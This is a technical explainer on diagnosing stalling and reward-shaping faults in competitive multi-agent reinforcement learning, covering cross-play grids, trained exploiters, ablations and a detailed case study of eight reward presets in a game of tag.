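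Such statistics need interpretation. Baker and colleagues followed the stages of hide-and-seek by measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, but the distances did not show which direction the objects moved. The reward was also hard to interpret, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock boxes to stop seekers from riding on them, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

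Video helps reveal distorted play, but it doesn't always show the quantities that matter. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched trained robots and judged whether they had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 for humanoids, where success can depend on speed or other quantities that are hard to judge by eye. For wrestlers, it is therefore safer to measure contact from the simulator's force readings than from video.

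The main score should be the outcome alone, with wins, losses and time-outs listed separately, but the return on the training reward is also worth reporting. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined eight driving studies with shaped rewards in detail and found that only three reported that return. Without that figure, readers could not easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from the agent's failure to maximise it.

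### Opponents from outside the training run

Cross-play shows whether a behaviour depends on the training partner. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) arranges the results in a grid, with each run's first player in the rows and its second player in the columns, so pairs that trained together are on the diagonal. In one simple game, agents lost 34.2 per cent of their reward when they played with a partner from another run, although both runs had used identical conditions.

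That figure is based on the two players' combined reward, which is always zero in a zero-sum contest. For sumo or tag, the grid should instead show each side's win rate and the time-out rate. It should also include agents trained on different rewards, because agents trained with the same faulty bonus may stall against one another in every cell.

A harder test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent to beat it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tested a poker agent that lost 0.72 per game to a strong general opponent, but about 2.2 to opponents trained to beat it.

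Most agents lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat them, so losing to one does not show that shaping is the cause. *FightLadder* (2024) took the highest-rated *Street Fighter* agents from five two-player training methods and trained a new opponent against each. The new opponents won between 88 and 100 per cent of games on average. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training the opponent needs, since a chess program with one obscure weakness is better than one that always resigns, even though a perfect opponent beats both every time. Smaller losses can also show progress. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), new opponents won about 1.0 per round against an early version of a Liar's Poker agent and about 0.25 against later versions.

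The new opponent used to test a stalling wrestler should train on the outcome reward alone. If it soon learns to walk up and push the wrestler out, stalling was not safe. If it never does, the stall may be good play, or the opponent may have failed to learn. How the opponent wins also matters, because it may exploit a weakness unrelated to stalling, as the blockers did when they toppled runners without touching them.

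The same method can estimate how often a competent attack would succeed. This rate is an input to the break-even calculation and cannot be measured from a staller's games. The designer freezes the opponent and trains a new agent in the staller's place, again rewarding only game outcomes. If the new agent learns to attack, its win rate is a usable estimate.

### Removing one term at a time

To find out which shaping term causes a stall, a designer has to retrain the agents without each term in turn and score them on outcomes. With six terms and three random seeds, this takes 21 training runs, including three with the full reward.

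Even then, two terms may hide each other's effect. A wrestler rewarded both for standing and for staying near the centre may keep standing there when either term is removed. Training some agents with the outcome reward and only one shaping term helps separate their effects.

### Eight rewards for a game of tag

*Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag* tests different rewards and different learning algorithms in a one-against-one game. It is one person's unreviewed project, so its figures are weak evidence, but few studies vary both.

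A seeker chases a hider that is 15 per cent faster around a 30-by-30 arena with four obstacles and a small safe zone. The seeker receives 10 for a tag and −10 if the hider survives for 200 steps. The hider receives −10 if tagged and 6 for surviving. The study adds eight sets of shaping rewards, which it calls presets.

| Preset | Seeker's shaping | Hider's shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Time cost | Survival bonus |
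| Pursuit | Larger time cost, reward for closing in | Survival bonus |
| Active | Time cost, reward for closing in | Survival bonus, distance and speed rewards, wall penalty |
| Both | As in Pursuit | As in Active |
| Sparse | None | None |
| Escalating | Rising time cost, reward for closing in | Survival bonus, distance reward |
| Coverage | Time cost, rewards for closing in and exploring | Survival bonus, distance and exploration rewards |
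| Kitchen Sink | All terms | All terms |

The wall penalty applies within 2 units of a wall and rises to 0.02 per step at the wall itself. A hider that stayed against a wall for a whole game would lose 4, a quarter of the difference between surviving and being caught. However, every preset with this penalty also gives the hider 0.1 × d/15 per step, where d is its distance from the seeker, and this reward can nearly cancel the penalty. For example, if the hider is in a corner and the seeker is on the diagonal from that corner, moving 2 units clear of both walls saves the hider 0.02 per step in penalties but loses it about 0.019 in distance reward.

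The author trained agents on each preset with two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns from games it has just played and limits how far each update can change the policy. SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses stored experience and adds an entropy bonus, whose size it adjusts automatically. Each combination trained for 5 million steps with three seeds. Every seeker type then played every hider type, giving 256 match-ups of 20 games each.

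Without shaping, the PPO hider camped in a corner. The unshaped PPO agents were the worst in both roles. The seeker won 7 per cent of its games, and the hider survived 7 per cent. The best hider was also trained without shaping, but with SAC, and it survived 87 per cent of its games. Every SAC hider survived at least 65 per cent of its games, while no PPO hider survived more than 45 per cent.

The unshaped hider received no reward for distance from the seeker and lost 93 per cent of its games, so camping in the corner was not optimal. The author calls the corner "technically optimal" only because it maximises that distance. Someone who had tried only PPO might have blamed the camping on the lack of shaping, but the learning algorithm made a far larger difference.

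Win rates against the training partner can be misleading. During training, the camping hider survived about 80 per cent of its games against its partner, the unshaped PPO seeker. In the follow-up with the 32-step fault, which was fixed before the main runs, the training win rate understated the strength of the SAC seekers. They won only about 15 per cent of their training games but beat PPO hiders 95 per cent of the time, while PPO seekers beat SAC hiders 2 per cent of the time. Carrizales, Zhang and Bihl also found, in a separate hide-and-seek simulation, that SAC agents had their greatest advantage against PPO opponents in both roles.

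It is unclear why SAC did so much better. The author first credited the entropy bonus, then tested this in *Entropy Temperature Ablation*. With the usual self-adjusting bonus, unshaped SAC hiders survived 75 per cent of games against a pool of SAC seekers, and they still survived 62 per cent without it. PPO does not always fail without shaping either. In a larger tournament, hiders from separate PPO runs that the author describes as unshaped survived about half their games, although these runs were selected from 20 configurations.

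The Kitchen Sink preset, which uses every shaping term, did not produce the best agents. The strongest seeker, trained with SAC on the Escalating preset, won 64 per cent of its games, while the Kitchen Sink PPO seeker won 60 per cent. The author suggests that the terms conflict, because the reward for exploring can draw the agents apart. However, the order of the presets is not reliable. When the author retrained SAC agents with different settings, Kitchen Sink came second of eight overall, Sparse third and Escalating sixth.

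The study also cannot show which term prevents camping. No two presets differ by a single term, and the wall penalty never appears without the speed bonus and the distance rewards. The author credits the wall penalty and the speed bonus, but testing that would require removing each one separately.

### Sorting a stall by its cause

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends taking a recorded run with unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Editing a recording works less well in a contest, because the opponent would have reacted differently to the changed behaviour. Playing new games with an alternative policy, either a simple script or an agent trained on outcomes alone, works better.

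Scripts are useful for testing a reward because they involve no learning algorithm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that some trained humanoids scored well on walking and crawling tasks while moving very strangely. The researchers then wrote scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards, so the fault was in the reward rather than the learning algorithm.

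For a stalling agent, the comparison can separate the rules, the shaping and a failure to learn:

1. Play several hundred games with the staller and several hundred with the alternative, against the same varied opponents.
2. Compare the average outcome rewards, using the discount factor from training. If the staller earns at least as much, the rules probably favour stalling.
3. If the alternative earns more, add the shaping rewards to both totals. If the staller now leads, the shaping is at fault.
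4. If the alternative still leads, the agent has failed to learn.

The result in step 2 is provisional, because a poorly played alternative can make stalling look better than it is. The result in step 4 is firmer, because the alternative is a better policy under the agent's own training reward, at least against those opponents.

The corner-camping hider wins if it survives until the time-out, so the comparison must test whether the corner is a good place to survive. The unshaped SAC hider can serve as the alternative because it had the same reward and met the same 16 seekers. Without discounting, the camping hider averaged 0.07 × 6 − 0.93 × 10 = −8.9 per game, and the SAC hider averaged 0.87 × 6 − 0.13 × 10 = 3.9. The rules therefore did not favour camping. Neither hider received shaping rewards, so step 3 changes nothing, and the procedure points to a failure to learn.

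The weak training partner probably contributed. The seeker caught the hider only one time in five, and the hider averaged about 2.8 out of a possible 6, so it was under less pressure to find a better strategy than it would have been against a strong seeker. Better seekers or a different algorithm would address this more directly than a wall penalty. Staying near walls is not necessarily a mistake in this game. In the later experiment, the SAC hiders that survived 75 per cent of their games spent 78 per cent of their time within 2 units of a wall, a strip that covers only about a quarter of the arena.
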